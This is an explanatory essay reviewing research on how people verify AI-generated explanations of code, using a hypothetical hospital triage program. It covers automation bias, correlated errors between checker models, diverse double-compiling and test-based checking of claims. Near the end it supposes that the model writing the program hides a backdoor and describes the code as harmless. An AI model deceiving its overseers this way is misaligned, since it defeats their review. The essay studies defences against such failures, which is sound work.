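Three participants in the reverse-engineering study reported a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input overwrite other parts of memory, in a program that had none. The model's output had suggested the flaw in each case. These participants spent more than three times the average time on the functions the model had wrongly flagged. Nobody working without the model reported a nonexistent flaw.

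But people also misread code when they work without a model. Twenty of the 96 write-ups contained at least one misunderstanding, ten by participants who had the model for that program and ten by participants who didn't. So the model may have changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number.

Basque and colleagues also compared the ten participants who understood code fastest when using the model with the ten slowest. The slowest asked it twice as many questions per function (3.43 against 1.71). They also used it about twice as much on functions longer than the median of 31 lines. For a typical function, nine of the ten fastest asked the model all their questions on their first visit to the function.

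It is hard to tell whether heavy use did harm, because people who are struggling ask more questions. Nine of the slowest ten were novices, compared with five of the fastest ten. One expert, though, admitted relying on the model too much and missing important details. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models explain code with fewer mistakes, so invented flaws may now be rarer.

### Deliberately wrong explanations

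To test whether readers catch false explanations, researchers have to give them some. Kaufman and Murali (2026) did this on a small scale with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Participants saw a short function and an *assertion*, a line of code that raises an error if some condition is false. A language model had written the assertions to state conditions that each function's result should meet. Participants judged whether each assertion was correct, and some also saw a comment that described the assertion in English.

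One function returns the elements that two lists share, in order and without repetitions, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it should return [1]. An incorrect assertion gave the expected result as [1, 1], keeping the repetition from the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion accepted it.

Across all 26 functions, participants recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Those who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, and those who caught the error took 123.

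A review with these rates doesn't remove many errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 assertions are wrong. The programmer would accept about 66.5 of the 90 correct ones and 5.1 of the 10 incorrect ones, so the share of errors among the accepted assertions would be

$$\frac{5.1}{66.5+5.1}\approx 7\%.$$

The review would have reduced the error rate from 10% to 7%, and thrown out about 23 correct assertions.

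The comments came in four versions. An exact comment meant the same as the assertion, while the others added a condition, left one out, or did both. Even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy, although Kaufman and Murali had predicted that comments would help. Readers with comments that left out a condition were right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% for readers with no comment, but they were more confident, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99.

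The evidence that incomplete comments lower accuracy is fairly weak. The statistically significant comparison was with exact comments ($p = 0.037$), and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The rise in confidence is better supported ($p = 0.005$) and is also worrying for the director, because omissions are already hard to notice.

Exact comments may have failed to help because they only restated the assertion. A programmer who knows what an assertion requires still has to work out whether the function should satisfy it. Similarly, a medical director may learn from a faithful explanation that the program ignores chest pain in callers under 30, but recognizing this as a mistake takes medical knowledge. The director has that knowledge and might catch faults that a programmer would miss.

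This experiment tested one-sentence comments on short pieces of code that the participants could see. The director would read a description of a program without seeing most of it, so a false statement should be harder to catch.

Other studies have mixed results on how much comments help. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood code from a language model in only 32.5% of 160 tasks, and comments made no significant difference. But *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) cites older experiments in which comments clearly improved understanding, including one where comments on individual Java methods helped but comments on whole classes did not. The quality of the text probably matters. In a 2020 experiment cited in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts* (2025), programmers did significantly better with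 summaries written by people than with machine-generated ones.

### Explanations that feel helpful

Readers often like explanations that don't improve their work. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) had language models rewrite the error messages that Python prints when a program fails. People found the new messages more readable and less demanding, but they did not reliably fix more bugs or fix them faster. *Not the Silver Bullet* (Santos and Becker, 2024) found that students fixed problems faster with GPT-4's explanations than with ordinary error messages in only one of six tasks. Explanations that an expert had written by hand did better, so explaining errors can help.

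In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) measured what people said about an AI reviewer and whether they followed its advice. Their 34 participants decided whether to accept nine changes to Python code, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o. The amount of explanation varied.

| What participants saw | Average trust, out of 5 | Decisions that matched the recommendation |
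|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, reasons and notes on specific lines | 3.99 | 77.5% |

People said they trusted the AI reviewer most when it explained most, but they followed it most often when it gave only general reasons. The notes on specific lines may have given them more to object to. All the responses that disagreed with or doubted the AI's reasoning came from the version with those notes. One participant overruled the AI because its reasons seemed to contradict its verdict.

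Detailed notes could help readers catch a bad recommendation, but this experiment didn't test whether they do. The AI's recommendations always matched the real project's decisions, so readers who disagreed with the AI got the answer wrong. The difference between the two versions that gave reasons was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a bug in the software that assigned the tasks may have affected the results.

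In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged a model's answers, some of them wrong, to questions that were not about code. The paper defines *false trust* as the proportion of wrong answers among those people judged correct. Participants who saw the model's reasoning or explanations accepted more of its answers, including more of the wrong ones.

### Automation bias

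*Automation bias* is people's tendency to trust an automated system too much and check less for themselves. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis (2026) writes that this bias leads people to accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems that the system didn't flag.

Spinellis argues that programming without AI has a built-in check on understanding, since people who don't understand unfamiliar code usually can't make a working change to it. When an AI agent has made the change and the automatic tests pass, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it. Reviewers may not realize this, because people tend to overestimate their ability to explain how things such as sewing machines and can openers work. Fluent AI-generated code adds to the problem because it looks plausible even when it is wrong. The same reasoning applies to a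 fluent description of code, and nothing checks whether a director who reads one has understood the program.

His essay draws on general psychology rather than experiments on AI-generated code, and some of its claims may not apply to such code. For instance, he expects junior programmers to be at greater risk, but Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience predicted accuracy.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for the second kind of error. In the study, 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. Those who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised and focused mostly on the places it pointed to. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not report a greater number of serious ones.

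The developers didn't accept the reviews blindly, though. In another version of the task, the supposedly automatic review listed every planted problem, but they still saved no time because they checked its comments against the code. Readers can carefully check everything an explanation mentions and still neglect the rest of the program.

An accepted mistake can also spread. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that links a code change to the wrong problem report. If a tired or trusting author approves the link, later agents will base their summaries on it. If somebody approves a false comment in the triage program, it could mislead the next explainer in the same way.

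Some people have the opposite bias. Most participants in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) were master's students, and some openly favoured fixes by people and distrusted those by language models. This attitude would protect the hospital from false explanations, but a director who held it might also reject an accurate one and be no better informed.

### Writing code and reading about it

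People usually learn how a program works by writing it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested how much of this understanding people lose when they use a language model. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method themselves, produced another with a chat model, and only read the task description for a third.

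The researchers then introduced four mutations into each participant's own solutions and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the mutations by reading the code. The researchers had not told them about this test in advance.

| | Code they wrote | Code they produced with a model | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
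| Average time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked places that were not mutations | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants were 20% faster with code they had written themselves than with code from the model, and found 11% more of the mutations. Memory accounts for part of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59.3% of the mutations they found in their own code and 34.3% of those they found in the generated code. They understood the generated code less well, but the model had cut average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15.

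Oertel and colleagues compared different ways of producing code, but did not vary whether the code came with an explanation. Among the solutions produced with the model, participants were slower to find mutations when more of the final code came straight from the model, and also when they had pasted more of the task description into their prompts. Results were especially poor when participants did both. This analysis was unplanned and doesn't establish a cause, but it suggests that people learn less when they hand a task to the model without thinking about it.

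Participants also had some idea of how well they understood their code. Each additional point on a five-point scale of self-rated understanding was associated with about 20% less time per mutation found. People may gauge their understanding more reliably after working on code than after judging someone else's assertion, a task in which Kaufman and Murali found no relation between confidence and accuracy.

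*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing explanations. In the study, 54 students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited the code directly, showed each edit for approval and summarized what it had done. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students with the agent built more accurate games and finished sooner, but scored much lower on questions about their own code, despite the summaries.

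They did worse at recalling what was in the code and identifying what its parts were for. There was no such gap on questions about how the website would change if somebody altered a piece of code. That is encouraging, because predicting behaviour matters more to a hospital than remembering what the code looks like. But those questions included the relevant snippet, which a director would first have to find. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less, much as in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues.

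The director neither wrote the triage program nor prompted a model to produce it, and so starts with the least understanding. This may not be a serious problem for short code. Participants in the mutation experiment found two-thirds of the mutations in code they had never seen, in about four minutes, with only a description of the task. If the director's question depends on twenty lines, someone who can program may learn more by reading them than by reading a page of explanation.

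### Making the reader do some of the work

If understanding comes partly from effort, an explanation might work better when it requires some. Basque and colleagues found that participants who named more functions and variables by hand, or added more comments and type information, tended to score higher. The names and comments that the model inserted were not related to understanding in this way. However, participants who asked for a summary and then renamed the function by hand tended to understand it faster. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes a reader commit to an idea of what the function does. People who already understand a function may also find it easier to name.

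In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Geoffrey Litt (2026) describes several practices he uses as a design engineer at the software company Notion. When an agent finishes a change, he has it write an explanation that starts with background, then gives the main idea, and then goes through the code in a sensible order. He still reads the changed code afterwards.

The explanation ends with five questions. Litt does not send code to others until he can answer them, because it is easy to read something and wrongly believe you understood it. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator" for work that could otherwise run ahead of human understanding. The quiz partly replaces the gate that Spinellis says is missing.

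A quiz can test whether the director has absorbed the explanation, but not whether the explanation is true. If the explainer wrongly states that the program raises the urgency level above 180, it may repeat the mistake in the answer key, and the director would then pass by giving the same wrong answer. The hospital can avoid this by taking the answers from the program. The director could predict the urgency levels of twenty invented callers, and a programmer could then run the program on them. A wrong prediction would mean that either the director misunderstood the explanation or the explanation was false.

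Litt also has agents build what he calls *micro-worlds*, small interactive tools for exploring how a piece of software behaves. One let him step forwards and backwards through a program's execution and see which rule applied at each point. Another split his website's move to a new framework into steps that he carried out by pressing buttons, with the old and new sites side by side. He felt this gave him about as much understanding as doing the move by hand, in much less time.

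For the triage program, a micro-world might be a screen with sliders for age and blood pressure that displays the urgency level and the rules that produced it. The director could move the blood pressure from 170 to 190 and see what changes. The screen would have to run the real program, because an imitation written by the explainer could contain the explainer's mistakes. Even then, it would show results only for the combinations the director tried.

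Litt reports his own experience, not an experiment. He thinks agents are getting better at verifying their own work, and that people should understand code mainly to contribute ideas about what to build next, rather than to check for errors. That may be enough for a designer, but a hospital that left verification to agents would again be relying on an opaque model, however well its director understood the explanation.

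## Does a second model make an explanation trustworthy?

A medical director who doesn't want to rely on one explainer can ask for another. An *independent explainer* differs from the program's author in model, context or both, so it may make different mistakes. If two descriptions of the triage program contradict each other, somebody can read the disputed lines. If they match, the director will probably stop looking, which is a problem in cases of *false agreement*, where both descriptions contain the same false claim.

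### What the hospital can make independent

The hospital can start by asking for the explanation in a new session, where the author's earlier messages about what the program was meant to do can't mislead the explainer. It can also withhold information, such as the original request or the first explanation, and use a different model from a different developer.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared several of these options. Changing only the conversation and the information made little difference. When Claude Opus 4.6 looked for errors in material it had generated, its F1 score was 28.6% in a new session without the original request and 27.1% in the session where it had generated the material. The difference was not statistically significant.

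Withholding the first explanation may matter more. Song mentions an earlier pilot in which reviewers who could see previous conclusions merely confirmed them. The second explainer should also write its own description rather than check the first one's statements. If none of those statements mentions blank blood-pressure fields, a model that only checks them has no reason to mention those fields. When there are two separate descriptions, a subject that appears in only one reveals an omission in the other.

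Whatever the hospital does, both models receive the same code, with the same names and comments, and their developers train them on overlapping text. A misleading function name may therefore cause both to explain the code incorrectly.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

There is a successful precedent for using one opaque tool to check another. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes his answer to Thompson's attack, in which a compiler secretly inserts a backdoor that is absent from its source code. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled its own source, the check has three steps:

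1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program, which is itself a compiler, to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The program from step 1 will usually differ from the suspect compiler, because two compilers rarely translate source code into the same instructions. But if the suspect compiler matches its source, the two programs should do the same job and so produce identical output from identical source. If the final comparison shows a difference, either the suspect compiler doesn't match its source or one of the method's assumptions has failed, such as the assumption that the compiler produces the same output every time.

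An attacker would have to sabotage both compilers to escape detection, and the defender can choose the unrelated one after the attack. That compiler can even be malicious, as long as it doesn't interfere with this check. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including one that contained deliberate sabotage and GCC, which is large and widely used.

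If a compiler passes the check, people can find out what it does by reading its source code. Somebody still has to read it, because a compiler can pass the check and still be harmful. Wheeler points out that some earlier proposals for using a second compiler only changed which compiler people had to trust completely. The hospital would make the same mistake if it discarded one explainer's description and believed another's.

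Explanations are harder to compare than compiled programs. Two correct explanations can use different words, and the same phrase, such as "raises the urgency level", can mean different things in each, so somebody has to judge whether they agree. Two language models can also easily misread the same line, whereas two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same backdoor by accident.

### Separately written programs

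Engineers have long hoped that teams working independently would make independent mistakes. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail on the same input.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual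 failure rates if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked for only one of the two angles that can show three points lie on a straight line. Programmers at different universities made the same mistakes, so the shared faults did not come from one school's teaching. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody.

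After some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded that the method might be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it was useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and obtained 48 working programs. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs, including some from different agents and in different programming languages, made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

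Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Voting worked well against mistakes found in only one program, but it couldn't remove those that most of a group shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), groups of three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The figure fell below 30% when one model wrote the whole group. Failures were even more likely to coincide on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. This is a problem for the director, who most needs a second opinion on cases like blank fields.

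### How often both models accept a false claim

These experiments concerned programs, but the same reasoning applies to two models judging claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the rate of false agreement. Consider only false claims, and suppose that the explainer accepts a share $p_1$ of them and a second model, the checker, accepts a share $p_2$. Let $E_1$ equal 1 when the explainer accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the checker. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so the rate of false agreement is the average of this product:

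$$FA=\mathbb{E}[E_1E_2]=p_1p_2+\mathrm{Cov}(E_1,E_2).$$

The covariance equals the correlation $r$ multiplied by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$FA=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose the explainer accepts 100 of 1,000 false claims (10%) and the checker accepts 50 (5%). The table shows how much the number of false claims that both accept depends on the correlation between their errors.

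| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the explainer's mistakes that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (0.5%) | 5% |
| 0.3 | about 25 (2.5%) | about 25% |
| 0.69, the highest possible | 50 (5%) | 50% |

The overlap can't exceed 5%, because the checker accepts only 5% of false claims. The last column matters most to the director, since the explainer has already accepted any false statement that appears in the description. With a correlation of 0.3, a checker that catches 95% of false claims in general catches only about 75% of those the explainer accepts.

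Correlation matters less when the checkers themselves are inaccurate. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude models review 90 code changes by AI agents. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at its low effort setting and 45% at its high one. Two reviewers that each accept 45% would both accept 20% of wrong changes if their errors were independent, and 28% with a correlation of 0.3. (The 45% may be too harsh. For 32 of the wrong changes, the stricter tests may demand something that the original task did not.)

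### Finding shared mistakes without knowing the answers

To use the formula, the hospital has to know which claims are false, and that is what it wants to find out. Gorbett and colleagues therefore looked for shared mistakes that anyone can detect without the answers. They gave each model pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. For the triage program, such a pair might be:

- The program raises the urgency level when the blood-pressure field is blank.
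- The program does not raise the urgency level when the blood-pressure field is blank.

A model that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both accept the pair share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate at which this happens the *consistency floor*, because the models must agree on something false at least that often.

The floor leaves out every case in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs. Both accept the false claim in ten pairs, and in six of those both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one model gives a consistent but wrong answer. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about which claims are true, no further analysis of the answers can raise this lower bound.

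A low floor is weak reassurance, because models that rarely contradict themselves will have a floor near zero even if they make many of the same mistakes. The hospital also has to choose the pairs carefully. "Raises the urgency level" and "lowers the urgency level" are not a suitable pair, because both are false if the program leaves the level unchanged.

### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

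Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families (groups of related models, such as Llama or Qwen) on claims about simple facts, short passages and film reviews, among other things. They corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. The typical share of jointly accepted claims that were false ranged from 8% to 37% across three datasets, where the consistency floor was 2% to 11%. On a fourth dataset, of simple statements, less than 3% were false. Half the claims in these tests were false by design, so the share should be lower for a reasonably accurate explanation.

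Choosing models from different families barely helped. The comparison used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounted for only about half of false agreement, and the pairs from different families included some less accurate models.

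Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. The hospital would therefore do better to measure how often two particular models make the same mistake than to assume that choosing models from different developers is enough.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found similar overlap among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed in more than 99% of such cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across developers. A stronger checker should make fewer errors, but those that remain may be more like the explainer's.

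Adding more models soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of nine models is worth. If every pair of judges has the same correlation $r$, a standard formula for the effective number among $n$ judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports an average correlation of $r = 0.39$ between its nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only $1/r$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, we would expect that on less than one item in the whole test.

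Neither Gorbett and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested explanations of code. Their models judged fixed claims, answered multiple-choice questions or rated job applicants. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written. When two models explain code, misleading names and code that resembles a standard algorithm can also lead both to the same error. The formula needs a value of $r$ for two explainers of a long program, and none has been measured.

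### Is the second model different, or just better?

Song's experiment comes closer to the hospital's situation, because the reviewers had to find errors themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. Two separate reviews by Claude found a combined 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found a combined 56.7%.

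The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. In a comparison limited to 145 errors, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. In Song's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from another developer, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

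The two models found partly different errors. The Claude review found 56, and GPT-5.4 found 35 of those and 29 others, for a combined total of 85. If their successes had been independent, they would have found about 96. Even this best pair missed 65 of the planted errors.

The exact percentages are uncertain. In other runs, the mixed pair found as few as 44.7% of the errors. Software checked whether a reviewer had found an error, partly by matching words against notes in Korean. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the software may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

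To tell whether a reviewer helps because it is a different model or because it is a more capable one, researchers need to have each model review both its own work and the other's. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read a draft without running it, then submitted a final program. The table shows how many final programs were correct.

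| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13 that had worked, so having a different model as the reviewer isn't enough. GPT-5.5 also improved its own drafts considerably, so a second look can help even without a second model. The models' ability explains these results better than the difference between them, although a reviewer that can rewrite the program is partly solving the problem again. A model explaining code can't correct a description that way unless it understands the code.

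### What disagreement and agreement are worth

When two explainers really contradict each other about what the program does, at least one is wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which one, but it is useful to the director because it points a programmer to the lines to read. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also supports using a second model this way. On questions of general knowledge and mathematics, a low probability assigned to an answer by a second model was a better sign of error than the first model's own uncertainty.

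Disagreement between models leaves many mistakes hidden. In the probe experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, it exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. It can also waste a lot of time when a model rejects correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test of twelve current models on hardware designs, in which all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

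Agreement between the two models makes a claim more likely to be true, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose a description has 40 statements, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the checker accepts 90% of the true statements and, as in the example with a correlation of 0.3, a quarter of the false ones. On average, it will flag about five statements, of which one or two are false. If someone resolves those flags correctly, the chance that the description has no false statements left rises from 13% to about 60%. With independent errors, it would rise to about 90%.

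The hospital can estimate the overlap for its own pair of models by giving both the 50 deliberately changed versions of the triage program and counting the changes that both miss. If one misses five and the other four, independent errors would produce 0.4 shared misses on average. Three shared misses would be a clear warning, although 50 changes are too few for a precise estimate of the correlation.

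A model from another developer is probably most useful against deliberate deception by the model that wrote the program. If that model hid a backdoor and described the code as harmless, nothing in particular would lead an unrelated model to give the same false account. But cleverly misleading names and comments in a single program might deceive both models, whereas Wheeler's attacker has to sabotage two compilers.

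A second explainer therefore lowers the error rate without ending the regress. The director no longer has to assume that one particular model is right, but still has to assume that two opaque models aren't both wrong about the same claim. Using a third model to check the second would require the same kind of assumption. Wheeler's method avoids this because its last step is an exact comparison that doesn't depend on another compiler. The regress ends for a claim about the triage program only when somebody checks the claim against the program itself.

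## Can the statements in an explanation be tested against the program?

Anyone who has the triage program can run it, so the director doesn't have to settle a doubtful statement by asking another model. Checking a whole description takes five steps:

1. Split the description into single claims.
2. Find the lines of code that each claim depends on.
3. Turn each claim into a *test*, which runs the program on chosen inputs, or a *query*, which searches the code.
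4. Run the test or query.
5. Show the reader the result next to the claim.

FaithDetector also begins by splitting an agent's report into claims. A split that drops a condition may turn a true statement into a false one. For example, "The program raises the urgency level for a fever unless the caller has just had a vaccination" is one claim and should not be cut off at "unless". The checker should also mark any statement that no run of the program could settle, such as a claim about why the model chose a threshold of 180.

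*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws, describes a useful way to link claims to code. A model checks claims from a static analyzer, which is software that examines code without running it. The model must quote the lines that decide each claim, then mark the claim as confirmed, unclear or refuted. One version deletes refuted claims, and another lists them with a warning not to rely on them. The hospital should keep them visible, because a long list of refuted claims is a reason to doubt the explainer's other work. The quotations let a programmer check each verdict quickly, but a model can quote a line correctly and still misread it, so running the program is better where possible.

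### Testing the three claims

To test claim B, that the program raises the urgency level above a reading of 180, the tester should compare the program's output at 180 and 181. Comparing readings of 120 and 200 would be a much weaker test, because the program would also pass if its threshold were 150. Other rules may interfere for some callers, so the tester should repeat the comparison with many ages and symptoms.

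Test calls can refute claim A, that the program never recommends homeopathy, but can't establish it. If a fault affects one caller in 20,000, there is about a 61% chance that 10,000 random calls would miss it. A query that lists every place where the code outputs advice is more useful, because it shows what someone has to read. To establish the claim for every input, someone needs an argument about the code, such as a proof.

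Claim C, that the program treats older patients fairly, needs rewording before anyone can test it. *AfterVibe* (2026) has a model turn the record of a coding session into yes-or-no questions that a reviewer can answer from the code, and tells the model to leave out vague questions such as "Does the code work correctly?" *Abductive Vibe Coding (Extended Abstract)* (2026) proposes that a model break a broad claim into narrower ones until each seems precise enough to verify directly. Software then checks whether the narrow claims together imply the broad one.

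The director might replace C with "No caller gets a lower urgency level merely for being older." A tester can check this with pairs of callers who differ only in age. But testing the software can't show whether this sentence matches what the director means by fairness.

The results might look like this:

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: never recommends homeopathy | 10,000 invented callers | No counterexample found, but not established |
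| B: raises urgency above 180 | 500 callers, each with readings of 180 and 181 | True for 488, false for 12, all over 80 |
| C, reworded: no lower level for being older | 500 callers, each at ages 45 and 85 | False for 31 |

In this invented example, the program might contain a later rule that caps the urgency level for callers over 80. Claim B would then accurately describe one rule but be false of the program as a whole, and the director would know to ask about callers over 80.

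### Generating tests from comments

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, automated much of this procedure and called it *document testing*. They first had three models write comments for 180 Java methods, 540 comments in all, and compared each comment with the code and the original developer's comment. At least half of the comments by StarCoder, a third of those by GPT-3.5 and a fifth of those by GPT-4 contained something false. Nine existing methods for detecting these errors, including asking a model whether the comment and code were consistent, had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy.

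In document testing, a model reads the comment and lists properties in the form "when this condition holds, the method does that". It then writes three tests for each property, and software runs them. The model sees the method's name and inputs but not the code inside it, because otherwise it might base the tests on the code instead of the comment.

The tests don't have to be perfect, as long as accurate comments lead to more passing tests than inaccurate ones. Suppose that a test passes with probability $p_1$ if the comment is accurate and $p_2$ if it isn't. After $n_p$ passes and $n_f$ failures, and treating the tests as independent, the odds that the comment is accurate are

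$$\text{original odds}\times\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{n_p}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)^{n_f}.$$

If $p_1=0.8$ and $p_2=0.6$, each pass multiplies the odds by 1.33 and each failure halves them, so about 2.4 passes cancel one failure. Kang and colleagues therefore scored each comment as $n_p-wn_f$, where $w$ is the weight of a failure. The score worked best with $w$ above 10. They labelled a comment inaccurate if it contained even one false statement, however many tests of its other statements passed.

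In a test on 141 comments by GPT-3.5, a randomly chosen accurate comment scored higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test excluded comments that were wrong only about the developer's intentions or that referred to code that didn't exist. One cut-off score removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If 20 of 100 comments were inaccurate, a filter like this would keep about 58 accurate and 11 inaccurate comments, so the share of inaccurate ones would fall only from 20% to 16%.

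Individual results were more useful than the scores. According to one comment, a method returns nothing when given an unknown column name. When tested with one, the method raised an error instead, so a reader could see exactly which statement was wrong. But another comment contained a correct warning that a method was out of date and might be removed in a future version. From this warning, the model generated the false property that calling the method would have no effect, so the test failed even though the comment was true.

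### Checking the tests with new code

To filter out bad tests in *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) also had a model write a new version of the code from the documentation alone. Their tool reports a mismatch only if the existing code fails a test that the new code passes. It reports nothing if the new code fails any test that the existing code passed, since the new code is then probably wrong.

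One mismatch was in a widely used Java routine that checks whether a text starts with any of several strings. According to its documentation, the routine treated capital and small letters as the same, but it didn't. The comparison was in another routine, so the mistake was hard to spot by reading. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1-mini directly, it usually found no inconsistency. Running the routine to check whether "HELLO World!" starts with "hell" reveals the mistake at once.

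Kiecker and colleagues collected 71 inaccurate descriptions that developers had later corrected, and tested the tool on both versions of each. Failing tests alone identified 41 of the inaccurate descriptions but raised 27 false alarms, while the full tool identified 15 and raised two. When one description in ten was inaccurate, 39% of the full tool's reports were correct.

CASCADE is designed to avoid wasting developers' time, but a hospital would probably rather investigate 25 more false alarms than miss 26 more false descriptions. The hospital should therefore investigate every failing test. It should also distinguish claims that passed their tests from claims that were never successfully tested, because CASCADE reports no mismatch in either case, even if its tests still won't run after three attempts to repair them.

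Both false alarms arose because a test and new code shared a wrong assumption about something the documentation did not specify. This is another case of false agreement, here between two pieces of a model's work. The researchers also ran the tool on real projects, mainly with an older model. Across the nine projects they list, it found 30 genuine mismatches and raised 44 false alarms. They reported 13 of the mismatches, and developers have fixed ten.

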